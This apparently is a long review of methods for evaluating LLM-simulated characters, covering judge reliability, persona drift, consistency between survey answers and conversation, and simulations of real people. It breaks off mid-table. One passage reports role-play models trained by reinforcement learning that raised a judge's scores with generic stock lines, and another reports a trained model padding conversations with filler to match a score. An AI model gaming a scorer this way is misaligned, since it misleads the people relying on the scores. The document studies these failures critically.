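On the other tasks in *Persistent Personas?*, the kappa between the judge and the researcher was 0.96 for whether a reply refused a request, 0.44 for which of two replies better answered a question in character, and 0.12 for which of two replies better carried out a general instruction. Luz de Araujo and colleagues attribute the 0.12 to pairs in which both replies were equally good. That is plausible, but a judge is also least useful for such pairs. The overall kappa of 0.65 pools all these tasks and hides the differences between them, much as the pooled 0.503 did in *SOTOPIA*.

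The strongest result for a language model as judge comes from *From Facts to Insights* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which studies characters that store their own interpretation of events as well as the facts. For example, a psychologist character who hears that somebody plays games late at night should remember this as a sign of fatigue. GPT-5.1 scored the characters' replies from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including consistency with the character. On 200 questions, its scores correlated with those of two annotators at 0.82 and 0.84, and the annotators' scores correlated with each other at 0.88.

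That last number, which the *SOTOPIA* comparison lacked, shows that the judge agreed with one annotator nearly as closely as the other annotator did. Agreement was easier to reach in this study, though, because the judge and the annotators all saw a reference answer, which made part of their task a comparison of two texts. The published correlations also combine the four qualities, so the judge could have been weaker on character consistency than on, say, use of the facts.

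Zhang and colleagues also report that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro agree more than 99% of the time, and this figure means much less. It compares the two judges' average scores for a whole system:

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{d} \frac{|s_d^{\text{GPT}} - s_d^{\text{Gemini}}|}{s_d^{\text{GPT}}}$$

Here s_d is a judge's average score on quality d. Two judges could disagree about every reply and still reach 100% agreement if their averages matched. The formula also tends to give high values, even 89% agreement between GPT-5.1's scores for the weakest system in the study and its scores for the strongest.

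### Lines that would suit anybody

The violinist is an obvious error, and a better judge would probably catch him. A reply with no errors can be harder to mark down. In *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained role-playing models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They repeatedly saw the scores rise while the models kept producing stock gestures, thoughts and lines that could belong to many different characters.

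A judge that overrates stock phrases can easily pass validation on an ordinary sample. If only one reply in fifty consists of such phrases, overrating them hardly changes the judge's correlation with human ratings. Training a model on the judge's scores then rewards whatever the judge overrates, so those replies become more common until they are the usual kind. A judge validated before training may therefore fail on the trained model.

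Xu and colleagues changed the training but kept the judge. For each word, their method measures how much the character's description changes the model's uncertainty about what comes next, and gives more weight to the words that the description affects. Five doctoral students then compared the results without the judge, and preferred the new model to the untrained one in 70% of comparisons and to models trained by other methods in 55% to 60%.

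An evaluator can borrow the idea without training anything. Give the judge Klaus's answers along with Maria Lopez's description, and see how far the scores fall. If an answer scores 5 as Klaus and 5 as Maria, the judge is rewarding good conversation in general, or the question doesn't call for any particular character. (The burning breakfast would probably fail this test for the second reason.)

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 both to reward one version of their system during training and to score it afterwards, which risks the same problem. They argue that the correlations with the annotators rule out a bias. Those correlations show that the judge's scores tracked people's across replies in general, but the judge could still have favoured the trained system over its rivals. A better defence is that a version trained on written examples, with no reward from the judge, scored 4.15, compared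 with 4.16 for the rewarded version and 4.01 for the best rival. The rewards therefore account for almost none of the system's lead.

### Order, length and family likeness

The order in which a judge reads two replies can sway its choice. *SOTOPIA* lists this among the known problems of LLM judges, along with factual slips and a preference for native speakers' writing. The usual remedy is to shuffle the order or run every comparison both ways. Luz de Araujo and colleagues shuffled the order and also told the judge in the prompt to ignore order and length. But in one rubric they told it to choose the first reply if the two were tied. With shuffling, this rule favours neither system but decides every tie at random, which may have contributed to the kappa of 0.12.

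A bias toward longer replies is harder to remove by shuffling, because length is part of the reply itself. Shao and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 marked their trained characters down for being brief. A warning in the prompt may not correct this, but an evaluator can easily check. They can cut a sample of long replies to half their length, keep the content, and ask people whether the shorter versions are worse. If people see no difference but the judge's scores drop, the judge is still favoring length.

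Judges may also favour models from their own family. *PersonaEval* treats this as established, but one of the two works it cites for the claim is a psychology paper on how people respond to the framing of a choice. The *SOTOPIA* averages are a rough check, and they don't show favouritism. As the judge, GPT-4 scored itself 1.65 points higher than people did, but it scored GPT-3.5 2.35 points higher and Llama 2 3.82 points higher. A judge that favoured its own family would inflate that family's scores the most. The check is weak, because a score of 9.28 leaves little room for inflation.

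Even a judge that treated every model alike might not rate believability as a person would, and for most purposes the person's judgement is the one that matters. A language model judge learned what students sound like from much the same kind of text as the model that plays Klaus, and both went through training that rewards a helpful manner. Smallville's residents agreed to nearly everything. A judge with the same habit might find that natural, and its high score would then reflect only the similarity between the two models. Adding a judge from another company doesn't solve this if its training was similar. Agreement between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, even if somebody measured it reply by reply, therefore couldn't show that either rates Klaus as a person would.

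### Calibrating a judge on human ratings

People have to stay involved, then, but they needn't rate everything. Suppose one version of Klaus has given 2,000 interview answers. The judge scores all of them, and people rate a random 200. The estimate of what people would have said about the whole set is

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{H}_{200} + b\,(\bar{J}_{2000} - \bar{J}_{200})$$

H̄ is the average human score and J̄ the average judge score. The slope b is how much the human score rises, within the sample, for each extra point from the judge. Suppose people average 3.9 on a sample of 200, and the judge averages 4.3 on the same 200 and 4.4 on all 2,000. If b is 0.8, the estimate is 3.9 + 0.8 × (4.4 − 4.3) = 3.98. If the judge scores everything too high by the same amount, the estimate doesn't change, because it uses only the difference between the judge's two averages.

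How much the judge contributes depends on its correlation r with the human scores. With n answers rated by people out of N scored by the judge, the estimate is as precise as one from this many human-rated answers:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1-r^2}{n} + \dfrac{r^2}{N}}$$

| Correlation with people | Where it was found | Value of 200 human-rated answers plus the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | GPT-5.1, replies with a reference answer | 507 human-rated answers |
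| 0.45 | GPT-4 in 2023, believability, model-played | 245 |
| 0.27 | GPT-4 in 2023, believability, human-played | 214 |

If the judge's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.82, its 2,000 scores add as much information as about 300 more human-rated answers. At the 2023 correlation for believability, they add only as much as 45, so rating another 45 answers by hand would be simpler.

The evaluator needs a separate sample of human ratings for each system being compared, because the judge's error can differ between systems. In *SOTOPIA*, subtracting the same average correction from every model's score would have left GPT-4's lead over Llama 2 at 1.18 points, whereas human raters put it at 3.35.

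At least two people should rate each sampled answer, so that the evaluator can compare the judge's agreement with a person to the agreement between two people, using the same answers and the same statistic. The evaluator can use half of the sample to improve the prompt but should keep the other half for the final check, since a prompt adjusted until it reproduces the human ratings of 100 answers will match those ratings better than it matches ratings of other answers. The evaluator should also report the results separately for each quality.

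A random sample may contain too few bad answers to show what the judge misses, so the evaluator should add some. The evaluator takes twenty good answers and makes a damaged copy of each, either by adding a friend Klaus never met or a fact he couldn't know, or by replacing the answer with a bland one that would suit anyone in town. The judge then scores the originals and the damaged copies, mixed in with the rest. If it scores a damaged copy as high as the original, the evaluator can't trust it to find that kind of fault, however well its scores correlate with human ratings on the other answers.

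A language model can more safely replace the human rater on questions that the transcript answers, such as whether Klaus refused a request or whether the buyer got the car. If people check a sample of its judgments, it can also rank systems that differ widely in quality, as GPT-4 did in 2023. Choosing between two good versions of Klaus is harder, because the model's bias towards one may be larger than the difference between them.

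A calibration against human ratings holds only for the judge, prompt and kind of character it was done with. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues fixed their judge to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 so that others could reproduce the scores. A newer model will probably be a better judge, but an evaluator who switches to one needs a new sample of human ratings to measure how much the scores have shifted.

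## Do characters stay consistent over time and act as they say?

A single interview can't show whether a character stays consistent over time or acts as it says. Klaus Mueller might answer convincingly today, answer differently tomorrow, and then do something that fits neither answer. Evaluators can check for this by repeating a question, testing the character after a long interaction, or comparing what it says with what it later does. Studies from 2023 to 2026 found failures on all three kinds of test. But people also change their minds and miss parties they meant to attend, so a character that is always consistent isn't necessarily a better imitation of a person.

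### The same question again

Suppose Klaus says on Monday that he would most like to spend time with Maria Lopez, and on Tuesday he says Ayesha Khan. He may have had a good talk with Ayesha in between, or the model may have given a different answer based on the same memories.

In the school scenario of *Lyfe Agents*, eight students decide which club to join while two of them, Lorenzo and Julian, recruit for an anime club and a soccer club. The interviewer asks each student to choose a club, three times before the simulation and three times after each of six simulations. The researchers reset the character every time, so no answer can influence the next. They sort the answers into "anime", "soccer" and "indecisive".

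Lorenzo chose anime in one of his three interviews beforehand and in 14 of 18 afterwards. Chance alone would produce a rise that large about 18% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that he became more committed to his own club. Three answers are too few to establish where he started. A character evenly torn between two clubs would give the same answer in all three interviews a quarter of the time. With ten interviews, that falls to about one in 500.

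The categories also miss some consistency. Many of Lorenzo's early answers named a "Sakuramachi club", after the town where the characters live, and these counted as indecisive. A character who named the same unlisted club every time would therefore be counted as indecisive.

Fatima's shift is easier to interpret. Her starting memories mention neither club, and all three of her early answers were indecisive. She later chose anime in 56% of interviews, close to the rate of her best friend Yi. Something she experienced could explain this change, and an auditor could look for that experience in her log.

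A murder mystery with nine characters most clearly shows the difference between a settled opinion and a wavering one. Francesco is the killer, and the only witness, Dmitri, saw him rush out of the hotel late at night. The published results give the average share of interviews in which each character named Francesco, with a ± figure that matches the standard deviation across six simulations with three interviews each. One can therefore work out how each character's answers varied across the simulations.

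| Character | Named Francesco before | Named Francesco after | Times out of three, by simulation (highest first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dmitri | 100% | 66.7% ± 47.1 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 |
| Marta | 0% | 33.3% ± 47.1 | 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Richard | 0% | 33.3% ± 38.5 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Ravi | 0% | 11.1% ± 24.9 | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Fatima | 0% | 11.1% ± 15.7 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Marta and Richard have the same average for different reasons. Marta's answers after any one simulation all agreed, so events in each one seem to have settled her view. Richard gave mixed answers after two of the six, where the same memories led him to name different suspects. Dmitri abandoned his own testimony in two simulations and kept it in four, and he never gave mixed answers. If he had named Francesco at random two times in three, his answers would have agreed within all six simulations only about once in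 700 tries.

The researchers describe resetting the characters for the club question but not for the murder question, and a character who remembers its first answer may just repeat it. Unanimous answers are evidence of a settled opinion only if all three interviews start from the same saved state.

An evaluator who wants to know whether Klaus has really changed his mind can save a copy of him before and after the simulation and ask each copy the same question ten times. If the answers shift, the evaluator can find the log entry that might explain why, delete it from a copy and ask again. If the old answer comes back, the experience recorded in that entry changed his mind.

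### A hundred rounds later

Isabella Rodriguez was an early case of a character changing over a longer stretch. Over her two days in Smallville, the other residents' interests shaped hers. When an interviewer asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it, although her designers hadn't written that into her character. The change is suspicious because she rarely said no to anybody, though a real café owner might also pick up a taste for Shakespeare from her customers.

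Persona drift is the gradual loss of an assigned character's traits during a long interaction. The character tends to drift towards the way the underlying model talks when it isn't playing a character, whereas a change of mind can go in any direction, depending on what happened. A test for drift therefore needs the model without a character as a comparison.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues had seven models from 2025 play eight fictional characters, among them the hunter Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* and the spaceship computer HAL 9000, and also ran each model with no character. Every conversation lasted just over 100 rounds. In half of them, the user interviewed the character about things like its childhood and favourite book, and in the rest the user made requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The researchers gave every model the same user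 lines, fixed in advance, and ran each conversation twice with the lines in a different order.

They then cut each conversation off at ten evenly spaced points, from start to end, and asked the model the same test questions at each one. They never added these questions to the conversation, so Gaston's answer at round 50 could not affect his answer at round 60.

The characters' knowledge, style and ability to stay in role all declined. Their personalities, measured with the Big Five interview from *InCharacter*, moved away from the reference values and towards those of the model without a character. By the last round, the characters' answers contained 41% fewer of the word patterns that set them apart from the plain model's, such as Gaston's "Magnificent". The longest conversation filled less than three quarters of the model's capacity, so running out of room doesn't explain the decline. Characters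 also faded in larger models, but less.

In-role scores fell faster in the conversations about everyday tasks. Part of that gap may come from the material, because a shortbread recipe gives little opportunity to show Gaston's character. The test questions avoid this problem because they were the same after both kinds of conversation. Personality drifted further after the task conversations, but results on questions about the character's own life and expertise did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

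Klaus spends most of his days in Smallville on tasks, which might make his personality fade quickly. His program partly protects him by putting a summary of who he is into the prompt each time he acts. But the program rewrites that summary from his memories, so a character's drift can enter the summary that is supposed to prevent it. This may have happened to Isabella.

### Drifting without contradiction

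A character can drift far without contradicting itself. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used three scores to distinguish these failures. They had small open models play a patient, a student and a chat partner in conversations of 10 to 60 turns. A language model judged the character's lines.

Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the character's description. If Klaus, the sociology student, mentions his chemistry degree, that line fails. Line-to-line consistency compares each line with everything the character said earlier:

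$$C_{\text{line-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\,\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

Here r_t is the character's t-th line, T is the number of lines, and J is 1 if the judge finds two lines compatible and 0 if not. Because the formula takes the minimum, a line fails if it clashes with any earlier line. If Klaus says he lives in the dorm and later says he lives alone off campus, the later line fails.

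The last score, question-and-answer consistency, uses diagnostic questions about the character's description. The judge infers from the conversation so far how the character would answer each question and compares that with the answer the description implies. For example, a patient whose description says that crowds frighten her might gradually become keener on large parties. Her answer to "Are you comfortable in crowds?" would then change, even if no two neighbouring lines contradicted each other.

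The line-to-line score is more likely to report false clashes as a conversation gets longer, because each of a character's lines is compared with all its earlier ones. If the judge wrongly reported a clash in 1% of comparisons, a perfectly consistent character would fail on its 60th line, after 59 comparisons, 45% of the time. Scores for conversations of different lengths are therefore hard to compare, even if the judge is quite good.

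The eight-billion-parameter Llama model playing a chat partner scored 0.99 for line-to-line consistency, 0.75 for question-and-answer consistency and only 0.62 for prompt-to-line consistency. Its lines almost never contradicted each other, but nearly four in ten didn't fit the person it was supposed to play. An evaluator who checked its transcripts only for contradictions would have missed this problem.

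Abdulhai and colleagues then used the prompt-to-line score as a reward in training. The score rose by 58.5% for the chat partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student, and stayed high in longer conversations. Human raters also found the trained model more consistent, which eases the concern that it had only learned to get high scores from its judge.

A harder problem, discussed among the study's limitations, is that the score may punish justified change. Untrained models playing a depressed patient tended to be "cured" after a few kind words, and the training was meant to stop that. But a patient who slowly feels better over 60 turns of good counselling also moves away from the description, and the score doesn't distinguish this recovery from an instant cure.

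### Direct questions may miss the drift

*SPASM* (2026), a method for generating long dialogues between agents, checks characters for drift without adding the interviewer's questions to the conversation. Before each turn, it gives a copy of the character the whole conversation so far and asks the copy a fixed set of questions about itself. It measures drift as the distance between the embeddings of the new answers and those of the original answers. This measure can miss contradictions, since "I love crowds" and "I can't stand crowds" concern the same thing and may have similar embeddings.

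Even a perfect side interview might miss a character's drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a model can keep answering direct questions in role while its in-role behaviour in free conversation fades. The study therefore scored the conversation itself. The character was a school student with ADHD who told a friend about the school day over 28 turns, 14 for each speaker. After every four turns, four language models rated the latest stretch on 18 symptoms, such as distractibility, without seeing the character's description. Total scores could range from 0 to 54.

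The experiments covered 1,200 conversations and used newer models than the earlier studies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, and the student had almost no symptoms left after 14 replies.

Leins and colleagues tried reminding the character who it was, in a message that only the character received. Repeating the full description slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. Reminders sent only when the character's score had dropped worked no better than reminders sent on a fixed schedule. The best remedy slowed the decline by 87%. It used a separate model to compare the character's latest symptoms with its early ones and write a specific instruction for the next reply.

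That figure leaves out the drop before the first reminder. The specially instructed students still lost 7.7 points from the first measurement to the last, compared with 19.9 for those given no remedy. The instructions also drew on the same 18 items that the judges scored, which gave this remedy an advantage over the others that has little to do with being a convincing student.

The fall from 27.5 to 7.6 may also overstate how far the characters drifted. The judges scored only the latest four turns, and a real student with ADHD might describe the worst of the school day first and then chat about something else. Rating real conversations between students and their friends on the same form would show how much of the decline is normal.

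### Interested, but not there

An interview tests only what a character says. Seven of the twelve residents invited to Isabella's party didn't come, and the Smallville researchers interviewed them afterward. Three gave reasons for staying away. The painter Rajiv Patel, for example, said he was busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested in the party but had not planned to come on the day.

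Judging by their answers, those four residents seemed to want to go. If the five who came would have said the same, five of the nine interested residents attended. Real people also say yes to parties and stay at home, so these numbers alone don't show a fault. An evaluator could look for one in the log by checking whether the party appeared in the four residents' plans for Valentine's Day. If it never did, the program probably didn't retrieve the invitation when it wrote the plan. If it did, something later in the day displaced it, as can happen to real people.

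Mannekote and colleagues asked models to predict what their characters would do. An evaluator can also survey a character's opinions and compare them with what it does.

### Surveyed alone, then paired

In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) surveyed agents one at a time, then paired them and checked whether their conversations went as their survey answers implied. They call the method Latent Profiling. The results below come from the study's 2026 version.

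They wrote nine statements at three levels of contentiousness, from "Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi" to "Immigration is a benefit to our country". For each statement they created 4,800 agents by combining age, gender, region, type of community and education with instructions that gave the agent no stance, a mild one or a strong one. For soft drinks, a mild stance was "You drink Pepsi", and a strong one was that the agent abhorred Coca-Cola.

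Each agent first rated its agreement with the statement from 1 to 5. It also answered nine yes-or-no questions about how easily other people sway it, and its openness score was the number of yeses. The researchers then paired agents to cover every combination of opinion, openness and stance. One agent asked the other whether it believed the statement, and they talked for up to five turns each. The language model Qwen3-32B scored how much the two agreed, from 1 to 5.

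Theories of attitudes and persuasion lead to six expectations about how such conversations should go. The middle column shows the results for Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the nine models.

| What theory predicts | Gemma 3 12B | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement falls as opinions diverge | Fell from 3.76 to 1.90 | 5 of 9 |
| More open pairs agree more | They did | 7 of 9 |
| Strong-stance instructions push opposed agents further apart | Agreement rose by 0.20 | 1 of 9 |
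| A shared dislike unites two agents as much as a shared liking | 2.6 for dislike, 4.8 for liking | 0 of 9 |
| The topic makes no difference if opinions match | It shifted agreement by up to 0.71 | 0 of 9 |
| Opposed agents with the least openness agree least | They agreed most | 1 of 9 |

The first two rows are the surface tests, which require only a broad trend. The other four are the in-depth tests, and no more than one model passed any of them. Mooney and colleagues conclude that the agents look human in aggregate but don't behave as their own survey answers imply.

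Some of the failures are real. In one printed conversation, an agent had strongly agreed in the survey that beaches are better than mountains. A few moments later he told his partner that he liked both, "but the mountains are where I'm from", and then that mountains were more his thing. His partner preferred mountains, so the two got on well, and the judge gave them the top score for agreement. Readers can only tell that he gave up his opinion as soon as he met somebody who didn't share it by comparing the conversation with his survey answer.

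The gap between shared likes and shared dislikes is less convincing. In one printed example, both agents disagreed that spring is better than autumn. One called autumn the best, and the other complained that spring was "muddy and full of sneezes". They agreed, but the judge gave them 2 out of 5 after every turn. Two agents who both opposed immigration got a final score of 1. The judge was supposed to score whether the agents agreed with each other, but at least in these cases it seems to have scored whether they agreed with the statement. If it often made this mistake, it would have lowered the scores of pairs who shared a dislike but not those of other pairs. This could also explain part of the topic effect, which was strongest for shared dislikes.

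The wording of the statements also matters. Four of the nine are comparisons, and an agent who rejects "Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi" may like Pepsi. Reversing the statement would turn a shared dislike into a shared liking without changing anyone's opinion. Running the test with both wordings, and having people score a sample of the conversations, would show how much of the gap between 2.6 and 4.8 is due to the agents.

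The openness score is also flawed. A yes to seven of the nine questions means that the agent is easily swayed. A yes to the other two, which ask whether it is comfortable disagreeing and whether it stands firm under opposition, means the opposite, but the published method adds up all the yeses. A thoroughly stubborn agent therefore gets 2 points, and an agent that says yes to everything gets 9. Some agents did get 9, so they claimed to be people-pleasers who also stand firm. Such agents may agree with their partners out of the same habit of saying yes, and that alone could produce the trend in the table's second row. This possibility also makes the failure in the last row harder to interpret.

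The models were small, with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters, and came out in 2024 and 2025. Larger ones might well do better, since the smallest models in the study often failed even the surface tests. But the method doesn't depend on these particular models, and it can detect something an ordinary interview can't. To apply it to Klaus, an evaluator would ask him alone what he thinks of Sam Moore's candidacy, then compare his answer with what he says about it to Isabella and to Tom.

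### How consistent are people?

Mooney and colleagues based their expectations on theories of human behaviour. They didn't have pairs of people complete the same survey and conversation, so it is unclear how many of the six tests real people would pass. Without that comparison, an evaluator may hold Klaus to a standard that no real student meets.

*Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated conversations with real ones. Models continued 300 excerpts from real business, academic and government meetings and debates for 30 turns each, and the real continuations served as the benchmark. A language model scored both versions from 1 to 10 for consistency and for cooperation, and marked ten kinds of lapse in individual turns, including contradictions, repetitions, interruptions and evasive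 answers.

The people scored 5.2 for consistency. The models' scores, when they wrote one turn at a time, depended heavily on their instructions.

| Model | Told to write human-like conversation | Also told to match the lapses in the transcript | Trained on real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.2 | 4.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.8 | 1.5 | – |

With ordinary instructions, the models were much too orderly. When the researchers listed the ten lapses and asked for them at the rate found in the transcript, the models mostly produced far too many. Having a model write all 30 turns at once nearly eliminated the effect of that instruction, and GPT-4.1 went back up to 9.3.

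The trained version of GPT-4.1 came closest to the human score, but it did so because it had learned to fill meetings with "Exactly", "That's right" and "Okay", repeatedly from the same speakers. GPT-5.1's score of 4.6 was also close to the human score, but people in its conversations kept misunderstanding one another. These differences from human behaviour were visible only in the counts of separate lapses, not in the total score.

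Those counts also show that people are inconsistent mostly in that they interrupt, repeat themselves and dodge questions, so a human score of 5.2 doesn't mean that they contradict themselves half the time. In a check on 1,080 turns, some by people and some by GPT-4.1, human annotators marked on average about 33 interruptions and 18 repetitions but only 6 contradictions. They agreed only weakly about which conversations contained contradictions, and the judge's counts hardly tracked theirs. A simulated student who changes his degree subject from one answer to the next is therefore not imitating typical human inconsistency.

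How much Klaus may vary depends on the question. He should always study sociology, but he may reasonably get up at seven one day and half past seven another, and his choice of companion for an hour could change with every conversation. A researcher could find the right amount of variation by asking real students the Smallville questions twice, two weeks apart, and counting how often each answer changes. Klaus should be compared with the students on each question separately, because a character who often changed his degree but never his friends could still match their average.

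## Does a believable agent behave like real people?

A believable agent sometimes behaves like real people, but a believability score doesn't show when. The simulated character Klaus Mueller has no real counterpart, so a judge can only say whether he seems plausible. Researchers who want to learn about people need a harder test, and the most direct one is to simulate a real person and compare the two. In a study of 1,052 Americans, simulations matched 72.8% of people's survey answers, while the people matched their own answers 79.5% of the time two weeks later. But the same simulations predicted how people would divide real money no better than guessing the average.

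### Accurate enough for what?

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 papers in which interacting language-model agents stood in for people, Smallville among them. Fifteen papers relied entirely on subjective validation, and 22 had it as their only main method. That category is broader than believability ratings. It also covers a researcher who notices something like an echo chamber in a simulation and remarks that real social networks have them too, without measuring either. Human or language-model judges were a main method in 12 papers, loose comparisons with known patterns in 14, and data from real people in 12. (Some papers had more than one main method.)

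The reviewers apply a standard called operational validity, an older idea from simulation research. A model has it if its output is accurate enough for its purpose in the situations it is meant to cover. The same simulation can therefore be valid for one question but not for another.

Their example is simulated social media. Researchers usually build such a platform to find out how a different feed algorithm would affect users, but then check whether the posts read like real posts. Unless the algorithm ranks posts by their wording, the result depends on how and when users react to one another, so the researchers should have checked those reactions instead. Larooij and Törnberg found this problem even in papers that made careful statistical comparisons with human data.

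Smallville has the same gap. To predict how fast news of a party would spread in a real town, a planner would need to know how often neighbours meet and whether they pass news on. The 100 evaluators ranked interview answers, which give almost no evidence of either.

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that convincing agents would not be enough even if they were easy to build, because people also respond to the rules and institutions around them. The same population, with the same preferences, can produce different outcomes under different voting rules or moderation policies. Small technical choices, such as the wording of a persona or the format of an agent's memory, can also change a simulation's result while every transcript still reads well. Li and Tao single out interview ratings, on which an agent with unstable preferences can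 score well by telling a good story. This is a position paper, so it gives reasons to expect these failures but does not measure how often they happen.

### Interviewing the person instead of the agent

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, use interviews to build simulations rather than to test them. An interviewer questions a real person, and the researchers simulate that person from the transcript. They then test the simulation on survey questions that the person has also answered.

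Park also led the Smallville study. The new one first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, with simulations that ran on GPT-4o. The version of November 2026 has a new title and reruns the simulations on a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. (Three of the researchers, Park among them, have since founded a company that simulates human behaviour. They designed the study and collected its data before that, and revised it afterwards.)

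In the summer of 2024, an AI interviewer talked aloud with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking follow-up questions. Its script came from the American Voices Project, a study of American lives that begins by asking people to tell their life story. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and the Big Five personality questionnaire. They also played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

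The program gave the language model one kind of information about each participant and up to four questions at a time. The model never saw the participant's answer to a question it was predicting. The researchers also removed 27 survey questions that nearly repeated something in the interview script, which left 150.

| What the model knew about the person | Survey answers matched | As a share of the person's own consistency |
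|---|---|---|
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% | 76% |
| Answers to the other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview transcript | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

(The last column divides the published averages. Working out the ratio for each person first could give slightly different figures.)

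The two-hour interview and the survey answers were equally useful, and each added something the other lacked. Removing a random 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When a language model reduced the interview to bullet points, which kept the facts but lost the person's way of talking, accuracy was 68.7%. The way of talking therefore added less than one percentage point of accuracy, though a rater would listen for it when judging whether an agent sounds like a particular person.

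### What it means to match a person's own consistency

People don't always answer the same question the same way, so it would be unfair to expect 100% from a simulation. Park and colleagues planned from the start to divide a simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{simulation's match with the person}}{\text{person's match with themselves two weeks later}}$$

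Suppose Dana answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. Her simulation matches 72 of her first answers, so its normalised accuracy is 72/80, or 0.90. Ed repeats only 60 of his 100 answers, and his simulation matches 57 of his first answers, so its normalised accuracy is 57/60, or 0.95. Ed's simulation gets more answers wrong than Dana's but scores higher because Ed is less consistent in his own answers.

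Normalised accuracy can exceed 1. Suppose somebody answers a set of yes-or-no questions twice, giving their usual answer to each question 80% of the time, at random. Their two sets of answers will agree, on average, on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the questions. A simulation that always gave the usual answer would match 80% of the first set, for a normalised accuracy of 0.80/0.68, or 1.18. The 92% in the table therefore doesn't mean that the simulations were eight points short of the best possible result.

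The scale also starts far above zero, since a simulation given only five demographic facts scores 76%. The interview simulation closed 47% of the gap between the demographic simulation and the person's own consistency, and the simulation given both the interview and the survey answers closed 65%.

Park and colleagues also scored the simulations against the answers people gave in a second round, two weeks later. This makes the comparison fairer, because a person's first answers had to predict their answers from the second round, whereas the simulations had been predicting answers from the same round as the material in their prompts. The best simulation matched 70.7% of the second-round answers, or 89% of the person's own consistency.

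### Right about many answers, wrong about the crowd

A simulation can match most of a person's answers by giving the answers nearly anybody would give. To check for this, the researchers compared simulations of 200 participants with a simulation that had no information about the person. Simulations built from demographic facts agreed with this uninformed simulation 75% of the time and with the person only 61% of the time. With interview and survey answers added, they agreed with the uninformed simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. A rater would have trouble spotting a generic simulation, because generic answers are plausible for almost everyone.

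Other errors appear only in the whole sample. Park and colleagues measured eight of them, and these four are the easiest to interpret.

| Measure | Demographic facts only | Interview and survey answers | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers to a question | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between an attitude and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
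| Size of experimental effects | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

Simulated Americans were too similar to one another, and each one's opinions were too consistent. One that was conservative about taxes was too likely to be conservative about everything else. Real people hold more mixed views, but a rater might well find the more consistent agents more convincing. Better information about the participants reduced seven of the eight errors by about half but eliminated none.

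The last row of the table matters most to anyone planning an experiment with simulations. In one of the five experiments, participants judged a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medication, either on purpose or by mistake. Across the five, even the best-informed simulations typically produced effects 4.9 times as large as the human ones. The number of participants an experiment needs rises with the inverse square of the effect, so a researcher who trusted the simulated effect would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the participants needed. The simulations did put the five effects in nearly the right order (a correlation of 0.92), but that correlation is based on only five experiments.

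The eighth error was in the money games, and extra information didn't help. In one game, each participant received $5 and decided how much to give to somebody else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the sample average for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The simulated choices were too close to the ones that earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may show how people see themselves and what they value, but not how they act when money is at stake. The agents whose conversations contradicted their survey answers also behaved differently from how they described themselves.

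Another version of the simulation used an open model that the researchers had trained on other participants' interviews and answers. It matched 75.2% of survey answers and reduced the crowd-level errors further. In the games, it became too generous instead of too selfish.

### What public figures went on to say

Few researchers can pay a thousand people for two-hour interviews, but public figures have already given interviews that researchers can use. For *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) gathered 23,536 transcripts of interviews with 1,000 public figures, averaging 11.5 hours per person. They based each agent on the oldest 80% of a person's transcripts and tested it on the newest 20%. The agent answered questions from the newer interviews, and a language model compared its answers with the person's.

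The main comparison covered 30,355 questions and the 100 people with the most material. GPT-4.1 played every role, and three other models separately judged whether its answers contradicted facts from the person's later interviews.

| What the agent received | Contradictions, judged by GPT-4o | By Claude Sonnet 4.6 | By Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multiple-choice questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
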